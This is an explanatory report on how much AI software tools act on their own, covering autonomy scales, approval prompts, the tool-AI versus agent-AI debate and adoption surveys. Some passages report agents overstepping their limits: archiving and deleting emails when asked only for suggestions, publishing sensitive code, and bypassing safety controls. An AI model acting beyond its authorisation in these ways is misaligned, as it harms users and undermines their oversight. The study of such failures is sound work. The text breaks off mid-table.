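# Degrees of AI Autonomy in Software Tools: Assistance, Action and the Human Override

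## Software that advises and software that acts

Software tools that use artificial intelligence (AI) differ in how much they do on their own. A spelling checker underlines a word and leaves the correction to the writer. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer while the programmer does something else. Many products fall between these two, and some let the user choose whether the program only makes suggestions, waits for approval before acting or acts without asking. That choice determines who makes a given decision, and often whether anyone sees a mistake in time to correct it.

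Researchers in human–computer interaction treat all of this as automation. In *Automation*, a chapter of their textbook on the field, Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025) use the word for both phrase completion on a phone and a car that drives part of a route alone, since in both cases a machine takes over part of a task. Designers have to decide which parts of a task to automate and how much of it to automate overall. One popular answer is to automate everything a machine can do. The user is then left with whatever the designers found too hard or too expensive to automate, and the machine's errors may go uncorrected until the user intervenes.

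### An email tool with five settings

An imaginary email tool makes the differences easy to see. Its maker offers five settings:

1. The tool suggests the next few words while the user types.
2. The tool drafts a whole reply and leaves it in a folder, where the user can edit, send or delete it.
3. The tool drafts a reply, shows it beside a Send button, and sends it once the user clicks.
4. The tool drafts a reply and sends it unless the user stops it within a minute.
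5. The tool answers mail alone and reports to the user once a week.

A tool's *output* is anything it produces, such as a suggested word, a draft or a sent message. Output is *assistance* if a person must take a further step before it changes anything outside the tool, and *action* if it takes effect there without that step. At settings one to three, a message goes out only if the user does something. At settings four and five, a message goes out if the user does nothing, which can happen while they are asleep or in a meeting.

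The wording of a reply can be the same at setting two and setting five. A draft that promises a customer a refund reads the same in the user's folder as in the customer's inbox, but the customer can start to rely on it only after receiving it. It is therefore hard to tell from the quality of the writing which kind of tool produced it. The one-minute delay at setting four is an old device. The textbook chapter reproduces a ten-level scale of automation on which one level gives the human a set time to veto a decision before the computer carries it out.

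### From a request to an executed command

A *language model* is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and it then continues any passage it receives, called the *prompt*, piece by piece. Setting one of the email tool needs little more than a language model. The model alone can only return text, so a tool that does anything further needs a second program that reads the text and carries out the instructions in it.

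That combination is what people usually mean by an *agent*, although there is no agreed definition. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a workable one: an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Here "tool" means a single function that the surrounding program offers to the model, such as searching the web or opening a file, which is a narrower sense than in "email tool". A *tool call* is the model's request, in a fixed format, for the program to use one of these functions.

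How the parts work together is clearest in a single job. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, follows one through Codex, the coding agent that OpenAI makes. The user types a sentence asking for an architecture diagram, a drawing of how the parts of a program fit together, in the project's README, the file that introduces a project to newcomers. Codex does not pass that sentence on by itself. It first assembles a much longer prompt, which includes:

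- a list of the functions available, among them one called "shell" that runs commands on the user's computer
- a description of the folders in which Codex may write and of its access to the network
- instructions on when to ask the user for permission before running a command
- the name of the folder in which the user is working.

The user's sentence comes last in the prompt. The model answers with a tool call that names the shell function and gives the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. Codex runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. The model can then return another call, such as one that writes the diagram. This cycle, called the agent loop, ends when the model returns an ordinary message instead of a tool call. Here, the model reports that it has added a diagram of the client and server. In Bolin's example, the user then objects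 that the bike shed is missing, and a new round starts with the whole history in the prompt.

The user in this story typed one sentence and read one sentence. In between, a program ran commands that the user did not write, and a single round can contain hundreds of calls. Bolin points out that a software agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the machine, while the closing message signals that the work is over.

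At a *permission prompt*, the agent pauses its loop before a particular action, shows the user what it is about to do, and waits for a yes or a no. This kind of prompt is addressed to the user, while the other kind is addressed to the model. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a typical moment in a developer's work, when an agent midway through a task asks to run a command or change the code, and the developer approves or rejects the request. The Send button at setting three of the email tool serves the same purpose.

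Wu and colleagues also distinguish between checking the code an agent produces and checking the actions it takes along the way. An agent can delete data by running a command or expose a password by opening a file, and neither action necessarily leaves a trace in the finished code. A programmer who reads every new line may therefore still miss what the agent did. Email tools have a milder version of this problem, since a user can approve the text of a reply without checking which old messages the tool opened to write it.

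### Two meanings of autonomy

Engineers use "autonomous" to describe machines, while in ethics and much ordinary speech it describes people. *Tool autonomy* is the extent to which a tool's designers let it operate without its user's involvement, and it increases from setting one of the email tool to setting five. *Personal autonomy* is a person's control over their own decisions and life. More tool autonomy sometimes means less personal autonomy, but because the two share a name, people may assume that it always does.

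Suppose a freelance translator switches her email tool to setting five. Within a month, it has accepted two jobs at a rate she would have refused and answered an old friend's long letter with three polite lines. The emails are well written and contain no errors, but the weekly report lists them only after the recipients have read them. She has lost some of her say over whom she works for and how she treats her friends.

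A second translator uses the same setting differently. Half of her mail consists of requests to confirm appointments, and an injury makes typing painful. She tells the tool to answer those requests and leave everything else alone. The tool works with just as little supervision on those requests, but she chose which mail it handles, and she spends the time she saves on work and people of her choosing. Here, more tool autonomy has increased her personal autonomy. Low tool autonomy does not guarantee personal autonomy, however. Someone who accepts every suggested word at setting one formally makes each decision, but may end up with letters that hardly express what they meant.

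The computer scientists Pattie Maes and Ben Shneiderman debated much the same point in 1997, in an exchange that Hornbæk and colleagues summarise. Maes favoured software agents that learn a user's habits and preferences and act without waiting for instructions, because they let people with limited expertise reach their goals in complicated surroundings. Shneiderman favoured direct manipulation, in which users move, filter and select things on the screen themselves, because it lets them predict what will happen, feel in charge and keep their skills. Maes's agents correspond to the second translator and Shneiderman's tools to the first. Later in the debate, both agreed that users should be able to manipulate the agents directly. This did not fully settle the question, and researchers held a similar discussion more than twenty years later.

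A tool's reach is separate from its independence. *Tool agency* is the range of things a tool can do, which depends on its access and its functions. At setting five, an email tool that can open only a folder of newsletters is as independent as one that can open the whole mailbox, the calendar and a payment account, but it can do far less harm or good. The prompt that Codex assembles covers both reach and independence. The writable folders and network rules limit what the agent can do, while the instructions on asking for permission govern how far it goes alone. According to Bolin, the folder limits apply only to Codex's own shell function. Functions that the user adds from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits, so a user can widen an agent's reach considerably without changing the permission setting.

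### Agents in everyday use

Research on how people work with automation grew out of safety-critical jobs such as air traffic control, where trained operators supervise machines. By late 2026, a large share of programmers do something similar in their ordinary work. Agents have spread furthest in programming. Software engineering accounted for almost half of a sample of nearly a million tool calls that Anthropic drew from its customers' software. The sample also included groups of calls that resemble the email tool at its most independent, such as systems that send meeting reminders automatically. It covers only one supplier and over-represents work that takes many small steps, as programming does.

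The best-known adoption figures come from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers that surveys its public every year. The share of its respondents who used AI tools of any kind rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026). Agents came later and spread faster. In the 2025 survey 31% of respondents used them at work. In a smaller follow-up survey in April 2026, with 1,100 respondents, the figure was 59%. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) gives the answers in full:

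| "Are you using AI agents in your work?" | 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, daily | 14% | 37% |
| Yes, weekly | 9% | 13% |
| Yes, monthly or less often | 8% | 9% |
| No, but I plan to | 17% | 4% |
| No, I use other AI tools that are not autonomous | 37% | 16% |
| No, and I use no other AI tools | 14% | 21% |

Nearly all of the growth is in daily use, and the group that uses only non-autonomous AI tools has shrunk by more than half. That looks like a move from assistance to action within about a year. The comparison needs some caution, though, because the share of people who use no AI at all also rose (last row). That would be odd in a period of rapid adoption, and it suggests that the two surveys reached somewhat different people. The April respondents included executives, students and academic researchers as well as developers.

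Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), based on more than 30,000 respondents, also suggests that use of coding agents is rising. It reports that 66% of respondents who use AI use coding agents, but because this figure covers only AI users, it does not continue the series from 31% to 59%. As Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains, respondents to these surveys choose to take part, and Stack Overflow finds them mainly through its own website, blog and email list. All these figures are therefore better evidence that use is rising than of what share of developers use agents.

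People who use agents do not necessarily trust them to work alone. In April, 63% of respondents said they rarely or never let agents run entirely unattended. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, and 6.6% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions at work.

Meanwhile, the products have begun to ask for users' approval less often. Claude Code was the coding agent that respondents to the 2026 survey used most. In March 2026 it asked by default for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) acknowledged that so many requests lead people to stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, from August 14, new sessions on its individual and team plans would by default use an automated check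 that reviews each action and allows or blocks it. In Anthropic's tests, the check caught more dangerous commands than people did. In late October the company began to extend the new default to most of its Claude apps. Users can switch back to manual approval.

Anyone who chooses, builds or regulates such tools faces three questions. The first is where assistance ends. A person who clicks Send takes a further step, but that step involves very little judgment when it is the fiftieth click of the morning and nobody has read the reply. The second is what a person gives up by adopting a tool. The first translator would find this hard to state, since nothing she could point to went wrong. The third concerns the *override*, in which a person replaces a tool's output with their own decision and that decision takes effect. At setting two the user can override everything. At setting four the user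 has a minute to do so, and at setting five the user can write a second email but cannot unsend the first. If the right test is whether a user can override everything a tool produces, setting five fails it however good the letters are, and the second translator ought to distrust the tool she chose, even though she is better off with it.

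## How to tell assistance from action

The email tool's five settings are easy to put in order, but where assistance ends is harder to say. With a Send button (setting three) or a minute to object (setting four), the user has a say in what goes out but may be too busy to use it. There are at least five plausible places to draw the line, and whether cases like these count as assistance or action depends on which one is chosen.

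### Five possible criteria

The simplest criterion is who takes the last step before the output takes effect. The user takes it at setting three, and the program takes it at setting four. This fits the way people assign blame, since whoever pressed the button usually has to explain the message. But much software has no obvious last step. For example, after the user clicks send, a mail program contacts a server, which contacts another server. The criterion also fails when someone writes an email on Sunday and schedules it for Monday. A program takes the last step, although the writer alone chose the words and decided to send them.

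Another possible test is what happens if the person does nothing once the output exists. This puts the line between settings three and four, and anyone can check it by walking away from the computer, without knowing how the program works or what the user intended. The scheduled email is not a counterexample, because the tool produced none of it. The test doesn't measure how carefully people act, so fifty replies that a user read twice before sending fall into the same class as fifty sent unread.

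An engineer might prefer to ask whether the tool changes anything outside itself, since engineers can list the files, accounts and machines a program can alter. This test explains why sending a message matters more than drafting one, but on its own it covers too much, because advice also changes the world once people follow it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern gives the example of route planners such as Google Maps. They only list routes, but so many drivers follow them that traffic patterns shift and the drivers become "appendages" of the software. If a suggested route therefore counts as an action, so does almost all useful advice.

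Researchers often distinguish assistance from action by who directs the work. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi, 2025) describes assistance as a human keeping control of the process while the technology automates or improves well-defined parts of it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) likewise describes the least autonomous agents as leaving long-term planning to the user and acting only at the user's request. Asking who chose the goal and the moment is a simple version of this test. It separates a tool that waits for a request from one that runs every night, but it doesn't always separate assistance from action. In Bolin's Codex example, the user chose both the goal and the moment, and the agent still ran commands that the user had not written. Autocomplete suggests words without being asked, but nothing happens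 unless the typist accepts one.

A final test is whether the person could have produced a different result. This comes closest to what people care about when something goes wrong, and it is close to the idea of an override. However, the answer depends on the user's skill. The same dangerous command would be assistance when suggested to a senior programmer who can see the danger, but action when suggested to a beginner who cannot. It is also unclear how far back to look for a chance to change the result. The user at setting four could have stopped the message, and nearly everyone could have declined to install the tool.

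### The definition

Under the most defensible definition, an output is action if, after it appears, it takes effect outside the tool without any step by the person whose decision it is. Otherwise it is assistance.

The main argument for this definition is that it classifies outputs by what happens when nobody notices a mistake, which is common because people are often tired, asleep or overworked. If a reply promises a refund in error, it stays in a folder if it is assistance and reaches the customer if it is action. The definition can also be applied without a theory of how the software works internally.

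Some details need fixing before it can handle difficult cases:

- The classification applies to single outputs. Codex's closing message is assistance, while the file edits before it were action.
- The count starts when the output exists. Switching the tool on last month was not a further step, because the user could not have seen this output then. Otherwise even setting five would be assistance.
- "Outside the tool" covers the user's files and accounts, other machines and other people. An effect does not count if it comes about only because a person read the output and decided to follow it. A route on a screen is therefore assistance, however many drivers take it.
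- The person who matters is the one with authority over the decision. The customer who receives a mistaken promise also did nothing, but checking it was never the customer's job.

### Hard cases

A spam filter moves suspicious messages out of the inbox without asking. If the mailbox owner does nothing, an invoice may sit unseen in the junk folder. This is action because the filter changes something outside itself, the mailbox, even though few people think of a spam filter as acting for them and most can get the message back. A filter that only labels messages "suspicious" and leaves them in the inbox provides assistance.

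A search engine's ranking is assistance to the person searching, because that person still chooses which result to open. The order strongly influences that choice, and a shop on the fourth page may lose customers because of it. When a video site starts the next video automatically, that is action, because the video plays if the viewer does nothing.

Autocomplete is assistance because the word it offers in grey disappears if the typist carries on. Autocorrect replaces a misspelt word unless the typist objects, so it is action on the document. It is still assistance with respect to the letter's eventual reader, because the typist has yet to send anything. When one tool sits inside another like this, whether it counts as assistance or action depends on the effect in question.

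A credit score estimates how likely someone is to repay a loan. Suppose a bank's clerks must approve or refuse each application and always follow the score. The score is still assistance, because an application stays open if the clerk does nothing. This is the hardest result of the definition to accept, and the European Union's highest court has taken the opposite view, treating a score that a lender relies on heavily as an automated decision. But the distinction has a practical use. If the bank's software refuses everyone below a threshold, the score is action, and someone has to change the software to get a different outcome. If clerks follow the score every time, the bank can instead change their workload, training or information, because they already have a chance to decide differently.

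An agent that can read but not write still acts when it reads the web, because it has to send requests. A search for a client's name together with the word "bankruptcy" gives the search company information. The agent sends the request without a further step by the user, so the request is action, while the summary that the agent displays is assistance. Read access can also come with a way to write. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the user wanted an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent published sensitive code in a forum reply and then reported the correct fix.

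Many software teams use a pipeline, a chain of programs that tests new code and puts it into service automatically. A coding tool's suggestion is assistance if a programmer has to accept it before it enters the pipeline, but the same code is action if the tool saves it in a folder that the pipeline automatically takes code from. The tool's maker may not know which arrangement a customer has, so readers cannot tell from a product description alone whether the tool assists or acts.

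### The agent that needs one click

If a coding agent shows a permission prompt before every command, each proposed command is assistance under the definition. That classification may seem too lenient for an agent that does all the planning and needs only the user's approval.

Feng and colleagues discuss safety frameworks, the documents in which AI companies set out which abilities would make a system dangerous. Some frameworks treat an agent's ability to complete a task on its own, such as earning money, as a warning sign. By that standard, an agent that succeeds alone looks more dangerous than one that stalls until its user approves a step. But Feng and colleagues argue that the two agents pose similar risks if the stalled one needs only a simple approval.

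How far this holds depends on how the user responds to the prompts. Suppose an agent proposes 200 commands a day, two of which would do damage. Without prompts, both damaging commands run. With prompts, only one runs if the user refuses the other, but both still run if the user clicks "approve" all 200 times. The remaining harm is the original harm multiplied by the share of bad proposals the user approves, so the two agents are about equally risky only when that share is close to one.

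Users may approve bad proposals because they are not paying attention, because a command is too technical for them to judge, or because they want the harmful result. The last possibility matters most in the example about earning money, since someone who means to run a fraud will approve every step. A permission prompt gives no protection against its own user, and how well it protects against an agent's mistakes depends on the user's attention and knowledge.

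Even if the user approves everything, an agent that needs a click stops when nobody is there to click, so it cannot go on deleting files all night. This benefit is modest, but it is exactly the difference the definition describes.

Agents that ask for permission often do a good deal between prompts. Feng and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that reports on the economic impact of generative AI and whose user only approves. It shows its plan without seeking comments, and it chooses and downloads data by itself. It turns to the user when it needs a password or a key to an outside service, and again to confirm that the report should be a casual document with bullet points. The user approves the format but has no say in the choice of data, which could affect the conclusions far more. The outputs that wait for an answer are assistance and the rest are action, but the agent's own judgment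 largely determines which are which. Feng and colleagues list as an open question how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval.

The one-click agent therefore counts as assistance for commands that actually wait for the user's click, though that label does not mean it is safe. Reclassifying the commands as action whenever a user stops reading them would make the category change from one hour to the next. It would also hide the possibility that better or fewer approval prompts could still make the click a meaningful check.

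### Tool AI and agent AI

An older dispute over the same distinction concerned much more powerful systems. Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means a computer far more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. The institute wanted to learn how to give such a machine goals consistent with human wishes. Karnofsky objected that the institute had neglected a safer design, which he called a tool.

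Karnofsky modelled his idea of a tool on Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver to follow it, change it or ignore it. In his comparison, an agent and a tool both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a set of data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the action's likely effects and other good options. Karnofsky argued that the calculation is a separate step in most software, so programmers can replace the instruction to execute the action with an instruction to explain it. He thought this should be the default picture of how AGI would work, since practically all existing software could run that way.

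The proposal contains two ideas. The first is that a program assists when it displays its result and acts when it executes it. The second is that a tool has no overall goal and therefore no reason to trick its user. A program can meet the first condition for assistance and still serve such a goal. For example, a shop's recommendations only appear on a screen, but the shop may have tuned them to sell as much as possible. Other writers use "agent" in a third sense. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, reserves the word for beings that act with forethought and intention, and concludes that current AI is a tool. Someone could accept that and still describe setting five of the email program as action, because the program sends a message whether or not it intends anything.

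Karnofsky also addressed an early version of the read-only agent problem. Critics had told him that a tool must collect data to score its options, and that collecting data is itself something an agent does. He replied that the tool could treat its data as fixed, perhaps with a small set of safe ways to get more, and otherwise explain what it proposed to collect and why. People could then relax human review step by step as each part proved reliable. This procedure is sensible, but it would gradually move the tool from assistance to action.

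In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, the institute's Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012) disputed the claim about existing software, pointing out that a computer does not ask its owner before it reallocates memory, and a car does not suggest a change to its fuel mix. People notice the software that consults them and overlook the rest. He also doubted that users could check the advice of a very capable system. A program might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no human could verify that the protein would fold as predicted. Yudkowsky admitted that he had made little progress in stating precisely what is gained when a human approves an AI's suggestion. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of the argument, made the point with a joke about a program that displays "press Enter for achieving peace" after working out how to bring about peace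 on earth.

Gwern accepts that tools might be safer but argues that they will lose out anyway, partly for economic reasons. If a human check takes up half the time of each decision, no improvement to the program can make the whole process more than twice as fast. As the program improves, the check holds it back more and contributes less. Gwern cites "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. The humans at first chose most of the moves, later picked among the programs' suggestions, and by around 2007 increasingly lost games through their own errors, including misclicks. People also mostly ask for advice because they want to get something done.

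Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to examine, run experiments and see the results will learn more than one that makes its best guess from a fixed dataset. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, and it became superhuman only by playing against itself. An agent can also do everything a tool can by limiting itself to communication. *Tools want to become agents* notes that the resources available for any plan include the AI itself, so a planning tool may find that the best plan is to put itself to work.

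Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, rejects the assumption that advanced AI must be one general agent. He pictures a growing range of services, such as translation or engineering design, in which agents are one class of product and "agency is optional". Human oversight need not hinder such services. In medical research, for instance, law and ethics require it, so it is part of the task. He also expects senior decision makers to keep their authority, because handing it over would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits. If time is short, he suggests, they could choose quickly and by gut feeling from a menu of excellent options. That answers Gwern's objection about speed, but it reduces the decision maker's role to approving with one click.

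Products on sale in late 2026 match Gwern's economic prediction, at least in programming. Daily use of agents has risen steeply in Stack Overflow's surveys, and Anthropic has replaced Claude Code's default requests for approval with an automated check. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about the dangers of AI, agrees with Gwern that laboratories make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. A system administrator had described the same pattern on a smaller scale in the comments on Karnofsky's post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The administrator would write a program to answer a question and, once it did so reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible.

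Karnofsky's expectation about the default has therefore fared badly in this field, but his technical claim has held up well. Calculation and execution are separate steps in Codex, so a permission prompt can go between them. However, the agent loop now alternates between the two, and each result can change the next command, so there may be no complete plan for the user to inspect beforehand. This supports Gwern's point about learning from action.

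Drexler's account partly fits the market. Companies sell agents as products, and people still choose what the agents work on. But an agent that can run any command on a computer is far more general than a translation service. His prediction about senior decision makers concerns superhuman strategic advice, so the success of coding agents is weak evidence for or against it.

### Advisers that began to edit

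Karnofsky's tool cannot act, because its programmers never wrote the instruction to execute. Many current agents can edit, delete and send, and only a user's instruction limits them to giving advice. Some of them act despite that instruction.

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied complaints about this and other failures. They gathered 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. They drew up a first list of failures from 120 posts in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user did not expect. They then had a language model search larger and larger samples for anything missing from the list, until nothing new appeared. The final list had 23 categories in seven groups. It excluded vague complaints and cases where the agent was simply unable to do the task, such as failing to solve a coding problem.

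A classifier built on the same language model then went through the whole collection and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. Two of the researchers labelled 95 posts by hand as a check. Averaged over the categories, 95% of the classifier's labels were right, but it missed about a third of the failures that the humans had found. One group of six categories concerns how much an agent does on its own authority:

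| What the agent did | Share of the 6,623 failures |
|---|---|
| Acted outside the scope of the task | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking | 4.2% |
| Bypassed a safety or security control | 1.3% |
| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 1.2% |
| Went beyond its role, for example from adviser to editor | 0.8% |
| Gave other agents unnecessary work or excessive permissions | 0.6% |

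The 0.8% amounts to 52 complaints. In one, a user wanted recommendations about a piece of writing, but the agent started rewriting sections of it. Complaints that agents asked too little outnumbered complaints that they asked too much by more than three to one. Other problems were more common than any of these, including running on without progress (15.4%) and ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%).

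These are shares of complaints, so they do not show how often an agent oversteps in ordinary use. People post about what they notice and find annoying. In July and August 2026, Mittal and colleagues showed short scenarios to 73 experienced users of agents and asked which failures they had met. Their answers bore almost no relation to the ranking on Reddit. Participants expected more serious failures to be harder to notice, and they rated failing to ask as both serious and hard to notice. There could therefore be few complaints about advisers that edit because they seldom do it or because users seldom notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, which is too few to tell which explanation is right.

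Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of overreach. In their opening example, a woman asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few messages. The deleted messages are only promotions, but she had not authorised any deletion, and people can regret such an action even when it does no harm. They built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions. In each task, the agent could finish the job properly, but nothing technical prevented it from overstepping. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs with four models.

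That rate comes from tasks that put agents under pressure, so they may do better in everyday use. Increasing the models' reasoning effort made almost no difference. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the others. The agents chose whether to consult, so the gap may partly reflect easier tasks or more cautious models.

A tool's access is a better guide than its user's instructions to whether it will only assist or also act. An agent with full access to a mailbox may act at any time, even if the user asked for suggestions. A user who wants only assistance has to withhold the means to act, for instance by giving the agent a copy of the mailbox and no way to send or delete messages.

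## Scales of autonomy for software tools

Classifying outputs as either assistance or action leaves out differences within each class. Settings four and five of the email tool both count as action, although one gives the user a minute to object and the other gives no warning. Researchers have graded such differences since the 1970s, and a designer can now choose among more than half a dozen scales. These scales differ more than their similar numbering suggests, partly because some grade what the software does and others grade what the user can still do.

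### Ten levels and four functions

The scale that later work most often refers back to comes from research on undersea robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Nobody could yet build a robot that would do such jobs alone, so the practical question was how to divide the work between the operator and the computer. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, set out the ten levels in roughly this form:

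1. The computer gives no help.
2. It lists all the options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto, then goes ahead.
7. It goes ahead and always tells the human afterwards.
8. It tells the human afterwards only if asked.
9. It tells the human afterwards only if the computer decides to.
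10. It decides everything and ignores the human.

The scale moves from assistance to action between levels five and six. At levels seven to nine, the computer acts first, and the levels differ only in whether it tells the human afterwards. This difference matters because a user who learns that the tool has promised a refund can still phone the customer. The scale is still used, and *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) relates its own five levels to ranges on it.

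Settings three, four and five of the email tool match levels five, six and seven respectively. Settings one and two both belong at level four because each offers a single suggestion, so a tool that supplies the next few words is placed at the same level as one that writes the whole email.

Parasuraman and colleagues offered a way round this by grading four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. On both systems, the email tool comes out roughly like this:

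| Setting | Ten-level scale | Gathering | Analysing | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Suggests words | 4 | low | low | low | none |
| 2. Leaves a draft | 4 | high | high | medium | none |
| 3. Waits for Send | 5 | high | high | medium | medium |
| 4. Sends after a minute | 6 | high | high | high | high |
| 5. Reports weekly | 7 | high | high | full | full |

The separate grades show the jump between settings one and two. To draft a reply, the tool has to open earlier messages and work out what the sender wants, and a user who reads only the draft sees neither step. From setting two to setting five, gathering and analysing stay the same while deciding and acting change. Parasuraman and colleagues argued that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing them, and that designers should judge each grade first by its effect on the human's workload, situational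 awareness, complacency and skill.

*You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026), a study of 448 Microsoft developers, uses a single five-level scale adapted from the human-factors researchers Endsley and Kiris. Each task gets one grade instead of four, which makes it easier to compare work as different as testing code and mentoring colleagues. At level one the AI has no part, and at level two it makes suggestions. At level three it produces the work, which takes effect only when the developer approves it. At level four it goes ahead unless the developer vetoes, and at level five it goes ahead regardless.

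Choudhuri and colleagues call the step from two to three the "action boundary" and the step from three to four the "decision-making boundary". Despite the names, the decision-making boundary separates assistance from action as this report defines them, because finished code that a person has not yet approved has not changed anything outside the tool.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues grade an agent's autonomy on five levels, according to the role left to its user. They illustrate every level with one imaginary agent that reports on the economic impact of generative AI. The request, the model, its functions and the computer stay the same, so any difference between the levels comes from design.

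At level one the user is an operator. The user decides, for example, to begin with published reports and turn to the data later, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises a report on request and completes lines of code. The agent acts only when the user calls on it or approves its suggestion. The user needs to control the plan and have a say before each action.

At level two, the user is a collaborator who shares the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it directly, perhaps handing over the reading and keeping the data analysis. Both write in a shared document. The user can take over the agent's part at any moment, for example if it starts looping or inventing references. This requires a way to pass control in both directions and a shared view of progress.

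At level three the user becomes a consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work, and it asks the user which literature to examine more closely or whether its references are reliable. The user can comment, pause the agent and have it redo a step. But the user may not be able to edit the agent's output or take over, so a user who knows exactly how a paragraph should read might have to describe the change and wait for the agent to make it.

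At level four, the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it gets stuck, needs a password or needs permission for a consequential action. Users can specify beforehand which actions need their approval. This level includes the agent whose user approved the report's format but had no say in the choice of data.

At level five, the user is an observer who can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. If the agent meets an obstacle, it tries other approaches until one works, and the user cannot give it any input along the way.

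| What the user can do | Operator | Collaborator | Consultant | Approver | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape the plan | decides it | edits it | requests changes | no | no |
| Edit the work or take it over | yes | yes | possibly not | no | no |
| Influence routine choices | yes | yes | when consulted | no | no |
| Approve or refuse consequential steps | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Shut the agent down | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

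The user can therefore lose the power to take over in the middle of the scale, at a level whose name suggests that the user has influence. Between levels one and three, the user goes from receiving the software's advice to advising the software. The off-switch remains even at the highest level, but it only stops the agent, whereas an override must let the user put a different decision into effect.

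Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of level five may usually outweigh its benefits. They defend it when the material is so complicated that a user's intervention would make the result worse, or when the agent works in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where its mistakes cannot affect anything outside.

The email tool fits these roles less neatly than it fits the ten levels. Settings one and two leave the user in charge, and setting five makes the user an observer. Setting three, with its Send button, could fit level one or level four. Approval before every action is a mark of level one, but a user who only approves what the agent has already decided to say is an approver, at level four. Setting four has no obvious place, because none of the five roles describes a user who can veto an action before a deadline.

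### Independence and reach

Autonomy and agency are easy to confuse because products often gain both at once. Feng and colleagues distinguish them using the example of an agent that can only use a calculator. This agent has low agency, but it has high autonomy because it runs all day in the background of another program, working through large volumes of sums without supervision. A second agent can use many functions but keeps asking its user for feedback, so it has more agency and less autonomy.

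Separating autonomy from agency gives a designer two ways to make a tool safer. If an email agent sends too many foolish replies, its maker can lower its autonomy by requiring approval for each reply, or lower its agency by limiting it to confirming appointments. A busy user may well prefer the narrower agent. The second translator chose this option when she let her tool answer only appointment requests.

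Feng and colleagues grade only autonomy. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, add a matching five-level scale for agency:

1. The model works only with the text it receives.
2. It can also use safe local functions, such as a program that checks a form for missing fields.
3. It can read outside sources but not change them.
4. It can make outside changes that are cheap to undo, such as creating a pending record.
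5. It can make outside changes that are costly to undo, such as payments and final submissions.

Safin and Balta argue that the two scales constrain each other. The more an agent does alone, the fewer chances people have to catch its errors, so its reach should shrink to what it can handle reliably. An agent that reads new legislation all day and posts summaries for staff can safely have high autonomy because it cannot alter any official record. An agent that can send formal notices is acceptable if an official triggers each step. They expect the most trouble from an agent that files contracts in official registers by itself, which rates high on both scales. They draw the trade-off as curves but assume no formula, so the scales can show that one design is riskier than another, but not by how much.

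Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from capability. A very capable agent can consult its user before every step, while a weak one can work alone on simple jobs. A high score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) therefore does not show how much freedom a product gives its agent.

### Finding the level by experiment

If autonomy differs from capability, ordinary benchmarks cannot measure it. Inspecting an agent's code gives a first impression but doesn't show how the agent and its user interact. Feng and colleagues therefore propose an *assisted evaluation*, in which a user is available to help and the tester looks for the least user involvement the agent needs to pass.

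The agent first attempts the tasks alone. If it reaches the pass mark, it counts as level five. If it fails, the user adds the help typical of level four, such as approvals and refusals, and the agent tries again. Each further round adds the help of the next level down. The user, who can be a person or another AI system, records every intervention. Since an agent might need five rounds, testers can save money by starting at the level they expect.

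Suppose a tester gives an email agent twenty customer letters and sets the pass mark at eighteen acceptable replies:

| Round | What the user does | Acceptable replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | 13 |
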